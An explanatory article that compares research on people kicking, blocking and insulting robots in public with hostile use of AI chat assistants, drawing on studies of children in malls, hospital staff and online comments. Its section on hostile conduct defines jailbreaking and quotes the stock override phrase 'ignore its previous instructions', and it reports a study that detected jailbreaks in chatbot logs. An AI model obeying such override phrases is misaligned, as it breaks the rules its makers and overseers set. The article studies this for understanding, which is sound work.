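# What field studies of people abusing deployed robots reveal about adversarial users of AI assistants

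## What counts as abusing a robot, and why compare it with hostile use of AI assistants?

Robot abuse is persistent obstruction, insult, physical attack or damage that people direct at a robot. The term refers to the person's behavior, whether or not a robot can suffer. Researchers have studied robot abuse since at least 2005, and it has become a practical problem for companies whose robots deliver food or guide visitors in public. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT also attract hostile users, and their makers have to decide how the assistants should respond.

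*Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (Blair, Gregory and Foster, 2025) describes three days with a talking robot in a large working church in the United Kingdom. The robot, a humanoid head with a projected face and a female-sounding voice, asked visitors survey questions and answered theirs about the building's history. A couple leaned on its microphone stand, right in front of it, to photograph the church. One visitor tried to roll its head by force, and a researcher stepped in. Then a group kept making off-topic remarks to it. The researchers had programmed the robot to end conversations that repeatedly strayed from the church, and when it ended this one, a member of the group called it "a whore".

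### Four forms of robot abuse

The couple with the camera got in the robot's way without abusing it. *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda, 2024) uses persistence to distinguish abuse from one-off interactions, such as stopping once in front of a moving robot out of curiosity about what it will do. Abuse includes blocking the robot again and again, shoving it or swearing at it.

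Other researchers define abuse differently. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, define robot abuse as actions that resemble aggression between humans. Carlson, Lemmon and colleagues (2017), in *This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners*, define it by intent, as verbal or physical behaviour "meant to damage, insult, or belittle another". Intent is hard for an observer to judge. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) describes how staff testing a Pleo, a toy dinosaur robot, hit it, smashed it against a table and strangled it. They had a sensible reason, to learn how it responded, but they laughed throughout. An observer can see persistence, though a definition based on it will also include some people who mean no harm.

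Four forms cover most of what people do.

*Obstruction* means blocking the robot's path or otherwise stopping its work. Sottile (2026) reports in *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* that Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor in Philadelphia, made a habit of standing in front of delivery robots she came across.

*Verbal abuse* covers insults, mockery and threats, like the remark in the church. Some people do it for an audience. *Sympathy as a Lens for Human–Robot Interaction* (Tolj, Neef and Bruno, 2026) describes a person in Los Angeles who follows, films and insults delivery robots for a YouTube channel.

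*Physical attack* includes kicking, hitting and pushing. *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* also counts indirect attacks, such as throwing an object at the robot, and attempts to overload it, such as hanging a bag on it to strain its motors. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) reports that people in American cities have kicked, beaten and defaced delivery robots.

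*Destruction* is damage that puts the robot out of service. *Why a pink potato-like robot is wheeling around Philadelphia* (Byrne, 2026) reports that people in the city have decapitated robots.

### Three kinds of hostile conduct towards assistants

An adversarial user insults an AI assistant, provokes it or tries to make it break its rules, which is called jailbreaking. These are different activities, though people often group them together. Insulting is abuse aimed at the assistant, such as calling it useless or threatening it. Provoking is saying something mainly to see how the assistant reacts. Jailbreaking is wording a request so that the assistant does what its makers trained it to refuse, for instance by telling it to ignore its previous instructions.

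There is good evidence that treating different kinds of hostile use as one thing is misleading. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors try out and compare chatbots. They checked the same messages with a list of word patterns for insults, threats, jailbreaks and other pressure on the assistant, and with OpenAI's moderation system, which flags toxic content regardless of its target. Agreement between the word list and the moderation system's harassment labels was 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The moderation system misses jailbreaks that are politely worded, and most of the messages that it alone flagged as harassment were requests for the model to produce something toxic. Jailbreaks were concentrated in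 the opening message, perhaps because users came with one prepared, while insults and threats became more common as a conversation went on.

In this data, the requests for toxic content come closest to provoking. A common template tells the model to pretend to be a member of some group and say something toxic. But we can't tell from the wording whether the person typing it is curious what the model will do or just wants a racist joke.

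Each of the three has a plausible counterpart on the street:

- Insulting an assistant looks like verbal abuse of a robot, and the words may be identical.
- Provoking looks like obstruction by the curious, who step in front of a robot to watch it cope.
- Jailbreaking is a harder fit. It is closest to physical attack of a particular sort, where someone forces the machine past its limits or takes what it is carrying. The vandal wants the robot to stop working, though, and the jailbreaker wants the assistant to work, only for them.

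Destroying a robot has no obvious counterpart in the use of AI assistants, since a user who wrecks one conversation leaves the model unchanged for everyone else. Where acts against robots and assistants do resemble each other, we would still need evidence from both settings to conclude that the people have the same reasons or that the same replies would stop them.

### The media equation and its limits

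In the 1990s, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people treat computers as social actors, applying manners, reciprocity and stereotypes to them, usually without noticing. This "media equation" is one reason to expect hostile use of AI assistants to resemble robot abuse. The effect seems to require very few human-like cues. WGBH's *no mercy for robots* (2013) describes an experiment in which people returned a computer's favours and retaliated against it, even though it had no on-screen face or voice and only answered questions. A fluent chat assistant ought to prompt social responses even more readily.

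Researchers still disagree about why people treat machines socially. The original theory held that people apply social rules to them without thinking. Other researchers think people consciously imagine human qualities in the machine. Yang and colleagues describe a compromise in which people respond automatically to very human-like robots but consciously project human qualities onto machines with few human cues.

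Abuse was an early test of how far the media equation extends. In *Robot Abuse*, Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005) reasoned that if it held completely, people would be exactly as cruel to robots as they are to each other. They could not ask volunteers to torment a person, so they took the human half of the comparison from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving a learner increasingly strong electric shocks.

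In the new version the learner was a robot with an expressive face and moving arms. Twenty students and staff at the Technical University of Eindhoven taught it word combinations and gave it a shock for every mistake, 15 volts stronger each time. As the voltage rose, the robot shook harder and spoke lines adapted from Milgram's script, such as "My circuits cannot handle the voltage." If a participant wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them to go on, up to three times. All twenty went to the maximum of 450 volts. In the version of Milgram's experiment that the team copied, 40% of participants did, and the average final shock was 315 volts. Bartneck and colleagues concluded that people have fewer qualms about abusing robots than about abusing humans, and that the media equation has a limit here.

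The result supports less than it seems to. The human figures came from Milgram's work, published decades earlier, rather than from a second group in Eindhoven. Participants showed compassion for the robot but continued because an experimenter kept telling them to, so the study measures obedience at least as much as cruelty. Everyone also reached the top of the scale, so the study could not reveal differences, a problem Bartneck and Hu (2008) acknowledge in *Exploring the abuse of robots*.

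The experiment suggests that people hold back less with a robot, but they may still be treating it socially. "Whore" is an insult for a person, and few people would think to use it on a ticket machine. Yang and colleagues note that some theorists have drawn the opposite lesson from the same theory, arguing that if people treat machines as social actors, aggression towards robots should mirror aggression between humans. On that reading, abuse is a case of the media equation.

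*Improving the acceptability of social robots* cites research in which people considered abusing a robot as immoral as abusing a human. Nishiwaki and colleagues cite a study in which people condemned bullying both robots and humans, but condemned bullying robots somewhat less. People can condemn an act in a survey and still commit it when an experimenter asks.

### What each kind of evidence can show

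Much of the work called "robot abuse research" measures what onlookers think of abuse. Yang and colleagues showed 201 people videos of about 35 seconds in which humans broke the legs off a spider-like robot, kicked a two-legged one, or struck and taunted a humanoid. They recorded the viewers' feelings and, by webcam, their facial expressions. Carlson and colleagues had an actor insult either a small humanoid robot or a laptop displaying a similar face in front of 80 participants working in groups. The participants saw mistreatment when the target was the robot but not when it was the laptop. Tolj and colleagues analysed 103,413 YouTube comments on videos of people abusing robots. These comments were made outside the laboratory, but the commenters were partly performing for each other. In some of the videos, a manufacturer shoved its own robot to demonstrate its balance.

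Studies like these help predict whether a bystander will step in, but they provide very little evidence about the person doing the kicking. They are even less relevant to chat, because a private conversation usually has no bystander, and the laptop result suggests that a bystander might not be much troubled anyway.

Laboratory experiments put the participant in the abuser's place and let researchers change one thing at a time. But participants have signed up, know they are being studied and often do only what the experimenter has asked. Samples are also often small. In a second experiment, Bartneck and Hu told 25 students to "kill" a small crawling robot with a hammer, to see whether they would go easier on one that seemed intelligent. The robot's intelligence affected how many times they hit it, but not a five-level rating of the damage. Dividing the students by both robot intelligence and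 gender left about six per group. A camera fault also lost the sound for two thirds of the students, so the researchers could not measure how long they hesitated.

In field studies, some people are cruel to robots without being told to be. In an experiment reported in *Too good to be true* (2024), passers-by met a robot without knowing that it was part of a study. Several stole from it or handled it aggressively, but nobody did the same to the human who took its place. Field observation also reveals behaviour that researchers had not thought to look for. According to *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation*, a field deployment revealed that young children deliberately blocked a robot, which started a new line of research. Field studies also capture people who behave well. *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants* describes a trial in a semi-public place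 where some people were rude to a robot while others were polite, curious or concerned for it.

Observational studies lack experimental control. A robot differs from a human in many ways at once, and *Too good to be true* acknowledges that it cannot determine which of them prompted the abuse. The record can also be limited. Blair and colleagues decided against filming in the church because asking visitors for consent would have changed how they behaved, so their account relies on one researcher's field notes.

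Observation also doesn't show why people abuse robots. A child who blocks a robot for fun looks much like Marvin, a retired professor who blocks them on principle. Her reason is public because reporters covered her case. PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026) reports that she was protesting against the loss of work for human couriers. Researchers have also interviewed children who abused robots, and Nishiwaki and colleagues summarize their most common reasons as curiosity, enjoyment and peer pressure. But self-reports can be inaccurate, and interviews reach only people who stay to talk, who are unlikely to include somebody who beheads a delivery robot at night.

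Conversation logs are nearly the opposite. They record every word, in order, from an enormous number of people, with no interviewer present to embarrass them. But the collection that Zeng and colleagues used has no user identifiers, so they could not tell whether fifty conversations came from one person or fifty. It dates from 2023 and comes from a site where people go to test models, so it is a poor guide to ordinary use. Hostility is also hard to identify. When they checked samples of the messages their word list had flagged, about 82% of the supposed jailbreaks were genuine, compared with 30% of the insults and under 12% of the profanity. Much of the rest was fiction, quotation and similar material. Logs also show the order of events but not their causes. For example, hostile messages are more common after an assistant apologises, but a conversation that is going badly would produce both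 the apology and the insult.

Settling that takes a live trial, in which the operator randomly assigns different replies to real users and records what they do next. For chat, a natural measure is the re-offence rate, which is the share of users who, after the machine answers an offensive remark, make another in the same conversation. Such a trial gives the best evidence of which replies work, but it can't show whether a user who stops has calmed down or gone somewhere else to be abusive.

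Robot abuse is worth comparing with hostile use of AI assistants because field researchers had information that an assistant's provider lacks. They could see who was abusing a robot, who was standing nearby and what happened just before, and could ask the abusers why afterwards. The provider mostly sees text and cannot question the people who wrote it. If people insult and provoke assistants for the same reasons they give for tormenting robots, the robot studies could help explain those messages. However, a chat user has no robot body in front of them, usually has no friends egging them on, and may simply want something that the assistant is refusing to give. Any of these differences could make a finding about robots in a shopping mall wrong for chat.

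## Who abuses robots in public places?

Children appear most often in field research on robot abuse, but teenagers, hospital staff and a retired professor have also abused robots. Most people who meet a robot in public leave it alone, and some go out of their way to help it. Published estimates of the prevalence of abuse range from about 8% to just under 50%. They vary so widely because researchers counted different things, and the highest figure doesn't describe people who met a robot.

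### Children and teenagers

Some of the earliest field evidence comes from a public demonstration of robots in South Korea. Salvini, Ciaravella and colleagues (2010), in *How safe are service robots in urban environments?*, observed that young people were extremely curious about the robots and "quite often" treated them aggressively. The team called this bullying, meaning improper and violent behaviour intended to damage a robot or stop it working. Strait, Sánchez Ramos and colleagues (2018), in *Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities*, add that encounters often escalated, without provocation, into kicking, punching and slapping.

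In Vice's *When Humans Bully Robots, There Will Be Consequences*, Pericle Salvini recalls that other roboticists didn't take the work seriously at first. Salvini was worried about safety. People already vandalise phone boxes, but a vandalised machine that moves around can hurt somebody.

In a later Japanese study, Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues observed younger children, all under ten, with a human-sized robot in a shopping mall, Vice reports. Children kicked, punched and beat the robot, and bent the joints of its arms and head. Some continued after it asked them to stop.

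Children may appear so often partly because of where researchers look. Shopping malls are full of families, and once children had attacked robots there, researchers had a reason to study children. To show that children abuse robots more than adults do, a study would have to count both groups in the same place and account for how many of each walked past. Salvini and colleagues come closer to this because they singled out young people among the public at one event, but they wrote "quite often" rather than giving a rate.

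Teenagers will abuse a machine even in a supervised classroom. Strait and colleagues cite a study of a female on-screen character that worked as a teaching assistant for adolescents. More than 38% of the students were abusive towards it, often in crudely sexual terms. Like a chat assistant and unlike a delivery robot, the character had no body to kick or block.

### Adults

Adults have done some of the worst damage. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* reports that San Francisco residents knocked over a patrol robot and smeared it with faeces. An animal shelter had deployed the robot to monitor homeless people. Its maker, Knightscope, told the magazine that an intruder fleeing a healthcare centre had deliberately driven over another of its robots.

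In both cases the robot was there to watch people, which gave the attackers a possible reason to want it gone. That makes them different from a child who finds a robot in a mall and starts hitting it. Some adults object on openly political grounds, like Carolyn Marvin, the retired professor who blocks delivery robots.

Popular Science doesn't report whether any of these people had been drinking, though alcohol is an obvious possible cause of attacks on the street. The damage alone isn't enough to tell, because a robot found on its side in the morning could have been pushed over by someone who was drunk, angry or showing off.

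### Staff who work beside a robot

A nurse may have to put up with a delivery robot on every shift, while a passer-by may meet one for only a few seconds. *Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) is an ethnographic study of a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot, based on closely observing people in their ordinary surroundings and talking to them.

TUG, a box-shaped hospital robot, carried supplies such as drugs and linen, found its own way through corridors and lifts, and announced its arrival. *How do people react to a robot colleague?* reports that staff on the post-natal ward loved it, and one called it "my buddy". Staff on the oncology ward found it extremely annoying, largely because it couldn't detect when they were busy. One nurse, interrupted during a phone call, swore at it and threatened to kick it "in your camera". Some staff kicked it, and more admitted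 they had thought about it.

Staff took the robot's behaviour personally. Interviewees felt "disrespected", and one complained of having to stand aside for patients while the robot "just barrels right on". *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* reports that some staff locked the robot away when they could, while others used it to make their daily routine more efficient.

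Differences in the work seem to explain this. Boinot notes in *A robot as a co-worker?* that the post-natal unit had fewer critical situations, its staff had less need to multitask, and someone was always available to load the linen. The robot's announcements were useful there, but on the oncology ward they added to the demands on staff who already had too many.

This is good evidence that circumstances matter, because TUG behaved the same way on both wards. Nobody assigned the staff to wards at random, though, so oncology nurses might differ in temperament from post-natal nurses. But their complaints were about interruptions and being in a hurry, which are features of the job. A larger limitation is that the study covered only one hospital, and ethnography isn't designed to measure what share of each ward's staff mistreated the robot.

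### How common is robot abuse?

*Verbal Disinhibition* cites earlier research in which the prevalence of aggression ranged from 8% for explicit physical abuse to just under 50% for verbal aggression.

The 8% comes from a study of children and a robot in a shopping mall. *Verbal Disinhibition* doesn't specify what it is 8% of, and a figure for children in a mall may not apply well to adults on a pavement.

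Strait, Aguillon and colleagues (2017) collected the top 50 comments on each of 24 YouTube videos of robots for *The Public's Perception of Humanlike Robots*. Half the videos showed very humanlike robots and half showed more mechanical ones. Research assistants marked comments that objectified the robot, for example by describing sex acts with it. They marked 44% of comments on the very humanlike female robots, compared with 4% on the very humanlike male ones. For the mechanical robots, the figures were 9% for female ones and 4% for the rest.

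The "just under 50%" figure is a share of comments about the category of robot that attracted the most objectification. The commenters were watching videos, and very few viewers commented. The video of Nadine, one of the female robots, had about 302,000 views and 293 comments, or roughly one comment per thousand views. The figure is useful evidence of how people write about female robots online, but operators can't use it to predict how many pedestrians will insult one.

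| Figure | What the researchers counted | What it is a share of | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Explicit physical abuse of a robot in a mall | Not stated | *Verbal Disinhibition* |
| Over 38% | Abuse of an on-screen teaching assistant | Students who used it | Strait and colleagues, 2018 |
| 44% | Objectifying remarks | Top YouTube comments on very humanlike female robots | Strait and colleagues, 2017 |
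| 32% | Objectifying, racist or hostile remarks | YouTube comments on three humanlike female robots | Strait and colleagues, 2018 |

Only the classroom figure is clearly a share of people who had interacted with the machine themselves, and that machine wasn't a robot.

None of the figures exceeds half, and field studies also describe a good deal of patience with robots at work. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) reviews research on commercial delivery robots in Europe, the United States and South Korea. Researchers repeatedly observed that people have to make allowances for the robots by clearing a path or adjusting how they walk. In Tallinn, passers-by helped robots stuck in the snow.

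A low rate of abuse can still be a serious problem for an operator. HitchBOT, a robot that travelled by asking strangers for lifts, was able to cross Canada and tour Germany only because people kept helping it. Two weeks into a trip across the United States, it was found in a Philadelphia street with its head cut off, and that one attack ended the trip.

For the same reason, news of smashed delivery robots, such as the report in The Business Times, is weak evidence of how the average person behaves. To calculate a rate of attacks, we would need to know how many trips the robots made and, ideally, how many people they passed. Attacks might increase only because there are more robots on the street.

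### Do people who abuse robots also abuse other people?

In *Verbal Disinhibition*, Megan Strait, Virginia Contreras and Christian Duarte Vela began with public Twitter messages to Bina48 and Sophia, two humanlike robots with their own accounts. A research assistant who didn't know what the study was testing marked each message as abusive or not. Abuse included sexual remarks, racism, threats and general insults, such as calling the robot stupid. For each robot, the researchers then randomly picked ten people who had sent an abusive message and ten who had sent a harmless one, for a total of 40 people.

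Next they collected 50 more tweets from each person, 25 from just before the message to the robot and 25 from just after, for a total of 2,000. Among people who had abused a robot, 15% of these general tweets contained abuse, compared with 3% among the others. The gap between the groups was slightly larger than one standard deviation (Cohen's d = 1.07), and psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large.

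The robot abusers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about the same as their average. Since no one's share of abusive tweets can be below zero, a spread that wide suggests that a few people were abusive much of the time while others hardly ever were. Even in this group, about 85% of tweets were harmless. Across all 40 people, 9% of tweets were abusive, but this isn't an estimate for Twitter users in general, because the researchers deliberately chose robot abusers for half of their sample.

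The result could mean that some people have a lasting tendency to be abusive and treat robots as they treat everyone else. It could also mean that the abusers were in a bad mood. Someone who has had a terrible day may insult a robot, a politician and a football referee in the same evening, then be pleasant for the next month.

The study can't distinguish a passing mood from lasting character because it sampled the tweets closest in time to the message to the robot. For a frequent poster, 50 tweets might cover a single day, which would reflect mood as well as character. A better test would compare the same people's tweets from several months earlier or later. If the robot abusers still posted more abuse than the others, passing mood would be a much weaker explanation.

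How to prevent abuse depends partly on whether it stems from a person's character or their mood. The researchers suggest that if the cause is character, a machine could learn to recognise antisocial people and avoid them. If it is mood, the machine might do better to detect that someone is upset and try to calm them down.

It's also unclear how far the result extends beyond Twitter. The researchers chose the site partly because they expected people to be less inhibited online. Someone who insults Sophia on Twitter might never attack a robot in person, and children who kick robots in malls may have no history of abusing anybody.

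Other evidence suggests that people bring existing prejudices to robots. In a 2018 study of race, Strait and colleagues compared YouTube comments on three female robots with comments on three famous women. Averaged across the videos, 32% of the comments on the robots were dehumanising, meaning objectifying, racist or abusive, compared with 14% of those on the women. The share was 42% for Bina48, which resembles a Black woman, 36% for Yangyang, which resembles an Asian woman, and 18% for Nadine, which resembles a White woman.

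We would expect that pattern if racists and misogynists treated robots as they treat people, only with less restraint. But each robot had just one video, so something else about the robots or the videos could explain the differences. The women were Beyoncé Knowles, Cameron Diaz and Liu Wen, and the researchers acknowledge that celebrities may attract friendlier comments than other women.

None of this shows whether men abuse robots more than women do. In their 2017 study, Strait and colleagues thought the YouTube commenters were probably disproportionately white and male, but they had no demographic data to check this. They measured the apparent gender of the abused robots instead.

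### Character or circumstances?

The Twitter study found large differences between people using the same website, while the hospital study found large differences between wards in one building using the same robot. These results are compatible, since an irritable nurse may be more likely than a placid one to kick a robot, and both may be more likely to do it on a ward where the robot keeps interrupting them.

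A setting's reputation doesn't reliably predict how people will behave there. Blair and colleagues were surprised that a visitor insulted their robot in a church, where people usually treat the building and its contents with respect. They suggest that visitors may not extend that reverence to a robot. The robot had just cut the group's conversation short, which may have mattered more than the place.

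Researchers would need to observe the same people around robots several times to tell whether abuse comes from their character or their circumstances. A child who kicks a robot while out with friends might walk past it the next day with a parent. A study that observed the child only once could count them either as an abuser or among the majority who leave robots alone, depending on the day. A robot that had learned to avoid the child would be avoiding someone who was harmless on most days.

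## Why do people abuse robots?

The best direct evidence about motives comes from interviews with children who had attacked a robot in a Japanese shopping mall. Most said they were curious about how it would react or that they enjoyed abusing it. Most also thought it was human-like, and about half believed it could tell what they were doing. So seeing a robot as human-like doesn't stop everyone from abusing it. Researchers disagree about whether it makes abuse less likely, partly because many have measured how much sympathy onlookers feel rather than what abusers do.

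### What the children said

Nomura and colleagues interviewed some of the children who had attacked their remotely operated robot, a Robovie 2, in the mall. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, by the robot ethics researcher Kate Darling, describes how the robot patrolled a shopping complex in Osaka. When somebody blocked its path, it politely asked them to step aside, and if they didn't move, it went the other way. Some children blocked it on purpose, and one of them called it an idiot eight times.

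The abstract reproduced in Improbable Research's *Little Kids versus (slightly bigger) Robots* (2015) defines abuse as frequently repeated offences, in words or actions, against the robot's role or human-like characteristics. A child could therefore abuse the robot without damaging it. For the interviews, though, the researchers chose children whose abuse was serious and included physical contact. They obtained valid interviews with 23 children aged five to nine over 13 days.

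Most of the children said they were curious about the robot's reactions or enjoyed abusing it. Pressure from other children was another common reason. Darling reports that 74% described the robot as human-like and 13% as machine-like, which would be 17 and three children in a group of 23.

Darling writes that half of the children believed their behaviour was "stressful or painful" for the robot. In their full paper, Nomura and colleagues report only that about half believed the robot could perceive the abuse. This is a weaker claim, because a child could think the robot noticed a kick without thinking that the kick hurt.

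Of the 23 children, 17 saw the robot as human-like and about 12 thought it was aware of what they were doing. The two groups may overlap only partly, but at least six children must have held both beliefs (17 + 12 − 23 = 6). So between roughly a quarter and a half of the children attacked a robot that they considered both human-like and aware.

The interviews can't show that children attack robots because the robots seem human, since the team interviewed only children who had abused the robot. Of those children, 74% saw it as human-like. If 90% of all the children in the mall saw it that way, those who did were less likely than the others to attack it. If only half of all the children did, they were more likely to attack it.

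### Why attack a robot that seems human?

The children may have lacked empathy. Darling suggests that people may learn empathy for others as they grow up, and compares the children in the mall with children who are cruel to animals. But she also describes a demonstration in which young children felt for a robot. The radio show Radiolab asked them to hold three things upside down: a Barbie doll, a live hamster and a Furby, a furry robot toy that protests loudly in that position. The children held the doll for a long time and quickly let go of the hamster. They worried that they were hurting the Furby, even though they knew it was a toy.

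To blame the abuse on low empathy, researchers would need to show that the abusers had less empathy than the children who walked past. Even then, low empathy would explain only why the abusers didn't restrain themselves, not why they wanted to hit the robot.

Laughter is poor evidence of a lack of empathy. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* treats the laughter of staff who battered a Pleo dinosaur as a sign that they didn't empathise with it. But in the few hammer-experiment recordings that Bartneck and Hu could analyse, almost all the students giggled or laughed as they destroyed the robot, and several said they felt bad about it. One protested, "The robot is innocent." Bartneck and Hu compare them to a participant in Milgram's experiments who said he had giggled because he was trapped in an impossible situation. That explanation works for someone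 under orders, but is less convincing for a child who can walk away at any time.

Curiosity explains more of the abuse. To a child who wants to see a reaction, a robot is a better target if the child believes it notices being hit, even though that belief ought to restrain them. Robovie also reacted reliably, by speaking and then changing direction, which a child could easily turn into a game.

Passers-by did something similar in the free-gift experiment in *Too good to be true*. Nine people touched the robot uninvited, and eight of them pressed its power button repeatedly. Twenty-one people stole cookies from it. The robot told people not to touch it, or not to take a cookie without permission. Two of them quickly walked away, but most of the others were amused and touched it more, until the experimenters had to intervene.

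But curiosity alone would probably wear off. Someone can find out what a power button does by pressing it once or twice, and a child who calls a robot an idiot eight times has had plenty of chances to learn how it responds. By then the child may be enjoying it. Children could start abusing a robot out of curiosity and continue because they enjoy it, which would also explain why the children gave both reasons. Making the robot's reaction completely predictable would test this. Children who were only curious should lose interest, while those who enjoyed upsetting it might carry on.

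Part of the enjoyment could come from having power over something that resembles a person. *Verbal abuse in human-chatterbot conversations* proposes this for chatbots, describing the user as the master and the machine as the slave. It also suggests that people insult chatbots to distinguish themselves from machines. Both ideas are interpretations of conversations, and the children in the mall don't seem to have described their motives this way. The first could still apply to them, because a five-year-old has few chances to order anyone around and Robovie gave way to anybody who stood in front of it.

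Imitation could explain the abuse regardless of what children think the robot feels. A child might kick a robot just because a friend has done it. Darling reports that abuse in the mall happened mainly when children were in groups with no adults nearby. This is consistent with imitation, though unsupervised children might also behave worse without copying one another.

The interview may also have shaped the children's answers. The interviewer was an adult stranger asking about a robot they had just been kicking. A child might have said "curious" because it sounded better than "mean", or agreed that the robot was hurt because the adult seemed to want that answer. But some children admitted that they enjoyed the abuse, so embarrassment didn't stop all of them from answering candidly.

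The children may even have formed their beliefs about the robot because of the abuse. PsyPost's *People attribute minds to robots and corpses that are targets of harm* describes experiments in which people read about somebody deliberately harming a patient in a vegetative state, a corpse or a robot, which a scientist stabbed with a scalpel. These readers attributed more of a mind to the victim than people who read about no such harm. If doing harm has the same effect as reading about it, some of the children might have started to think of Robovie as aware only after they had hit it, and interviews held after the abuse can't rule that out.

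Of these explanations, curiosity and enjoyment of the robot's reaction fit the evidence best. The children gave those reasons, adults behaved the same way with a different robot, and the explanation doesn't assume that the abusers are unusually cruel. Imitation probably matters too, but it can't explain why the first person abuses the robot.

### Frustrated adults

Some adults abuse robots out of anger, a motive that was probably unimportant in the mall. The oncology nurses who kicked their hospital's delivery robot were angry because it kept interrupting them.

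Frustration drives aggression towards chatbots too, according to two online experiments in *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents* (Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2023). In the first, 175 people used a chatbot that worked without errors, and the researchers found no increase in frustration or aggression. In the second, 201 people used one that made a series of errors. The errors frustrated them, and frustration led to aggression, especially among impulsive people.

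The children weren't relying on Robovie for any task, and it gave way when they blocked it. A more reliable robot might have made the nurses less angry, but the children would have enjoyed tormenting it just as much. Other adults resent robots for replacing workers, and people who jailbreak assistants may have other motives.

### Does human-likeness protect a robot?

A robot can be human-like because it looks or acts like a person, or because somebody believes that it has a mind. The two don't always occur together, so a box on wheels can seem cleverer than a robot with a lifelike face.

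In their hammer experiment, Bartneck and Hu varied how clever the crawling robot seemed when following a torch. The "smart" version had both light sensors at their highest sensitivity. The "stupid" version had one at its highest and the other at its lowest, so it was biased towards one side and struggled to reach the light. After each student had played with a robot for three minutes, the experimenter said that it hadn't evolved enough intelligence and that the student had to kill it to stop it passing on its "genes". Students gave the stupid robot three times as many blows as the smart one (p = .045).

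This may not show that intelligence protects a robot, because more blows don't necessarily mean more cruelty. The students had to continue until the robot stopped moving and its lights went out, so someone who tapped it timidly would need more blows than someone who smashed it immediately. The number of blows did not correlate significantly with the number of pieces the robot broke into. Bartneck and Hu suggest that a single hard blow could have been a mercy killing by a student who thought the robot was "sort of alive". Students might also have gone easier on the smart robot because it seemed more expensive.

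The result also doesn't show whether people in a mall would be less likely to attack a robot that seems intelligent, because the students were following orders.

### Believing that a robot has a mind

In *Mindless Robots get Bullied* (2018), Merel Keijsers and Christoph Bartneck tested whether the psychology of bullying between people also applies to robots. They focused on dehumanisation, in which an aggressor sees the victim as less able to think and feel, and so finds it easier to hurt them. Participants met a virtual robot online. The researchers varied how human-like it was, made some participants feel powerful beforehand, and measured how aggressively people replied.

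The less mind people attributed to the robot, the more aggressive their replies were. The robot's human-likeness did not predict aggression by itself. Making people feel powerful didn't change how much mind they attributed to the robot, although research on human bullying had suggested that they would attribute less and abuse the robot more. Among people made to feel powerful, the less human-like robot received significantly less abuse.

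If this is right, giving a robot a more human face would help prevent insults only if the face convinced people that the robot could think or feel.

Keijsers, Bartneck and others followed this with a larger experiment in 2021. In it, 143 people saw an animated robot online and 74 sat in front of a real one, a child-like humanoid called Nao. The robot had to identify the emotion on a series of faces. After each answer, the participant set its energy supply from 0 to 100. Lower settings dimmed its lights and made its speech slow and slurred. The researchers treated low settings after a wrong answer as harsh punishment.

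They also made some participants "teachers", who decided which answers were correct, and others "assistants", who had to accept the answers they were given. They showed some participants an extra 20 seconds of video about the dangers of robots and AI, such as the loss of jobs. At the end, everyone rated the robot's ability to think and feel.

The relationship between attributing a mind to the robot and punishing it depended heavily on the situation. Adding up the coefficients in the researchers' statistical model gives the predicted difference in energy between people who attributed the most mind to the robot and those who attributed the least. A positive number means that people who attributed more mind to the robot were kinder.

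| Participant's role | No warning about robots | Warning about robots |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | +40 points | −28 points |
| Teacher | −13 points | About 0 |

Among assistants who hadn't seen the warning, those who thought the robot had more of a mind treated it more gently, as in the earlier experiment. Assistants who had seen the warning treated the robot more harshly the more of a mind they thought it had. The researchers suggest that a capable mind makes a robot more alarming to someone who has been thinking about robots taking over. Teachers' beliefs about the robot's mind made little difference to how they treated it.

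These results are less certain than they look. The 40-point difference barely reached statistical significance (p = .05), and the model included many combinations of factors, which makes chance patterns more likely. People who saw the warning didn't report feeling more threatened, so something else in the video might have changed their behaviour. Participants rated the robot's mind after punishing it, so those who punished it harshly could have rated its mind lower to excuse themselves.

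Cutting a robot's energy when it makes a mistake is also very different from kicking it in a mall. The participants' job was to give feedback, and the researchers warn against generalising directly from the punishments to abuse.

Neither experiment offers much support for the idea that feeling powerful makes people abuse robots. However, both tested people who already had power. A child might torment a robot in order to feel powerful, and giving an adult the title of "teacher" doesn't test that possibility.

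People were generally gentler with the real robot than with the animated one, though this also depended on their role and the warning. But the researchers recruited the two groups differently. The online participants were mostly Americans and averaged about 40 years old, whereas the others came through a campus and student Facebook groups and were mostly in their twenties. Any of these differences could have affected how they treated the robot, so the result may not predict harsher treatment of chat assistants, which have no body.

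### Do people abuse human-like chatbots more?

Keijsers and colleagues also analysed 283 conversations between users and Cleverbot, a chatbot that people talk to for entertainment. Users made more aggressive and sexual comments when Cleverbot behaved more like a human. This seems to contradict the idea that human-likeness protects machines from abuse. The users had chosen to chat, rather than being volunteers following instructions.

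However, the researchers didn't control how human-like Cleverbot was, so they couldn't tell whether seeming human led people to abuse it or the abuse made it seem human. Cleverbot builds its replies from what people have typed to it in the past, so it might have answered an insult with a human-sounding insult.

Brendel and colleagues provide better evidence about causes because they chose how human-like their chatbots were. When the chatbots made errors, people became frustrated and aggressive even with the human-like one. But Silicon's *Dumb Computer! Why Chatbots are Offended* reports that people were less aggressive towards the human-like chatbot and used less offensive language. That chatbot also made users more satisfied in general, which reduced their frustration.

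Both results could be right, since the users were in different situations. Someone annoyed by a faulty chatbot may swear at it less if it resembles a person, just as many people would be more careful with a human clerk. Someone who visits Cleverbot for fun may find a human-like bot more entertaining to provoke.

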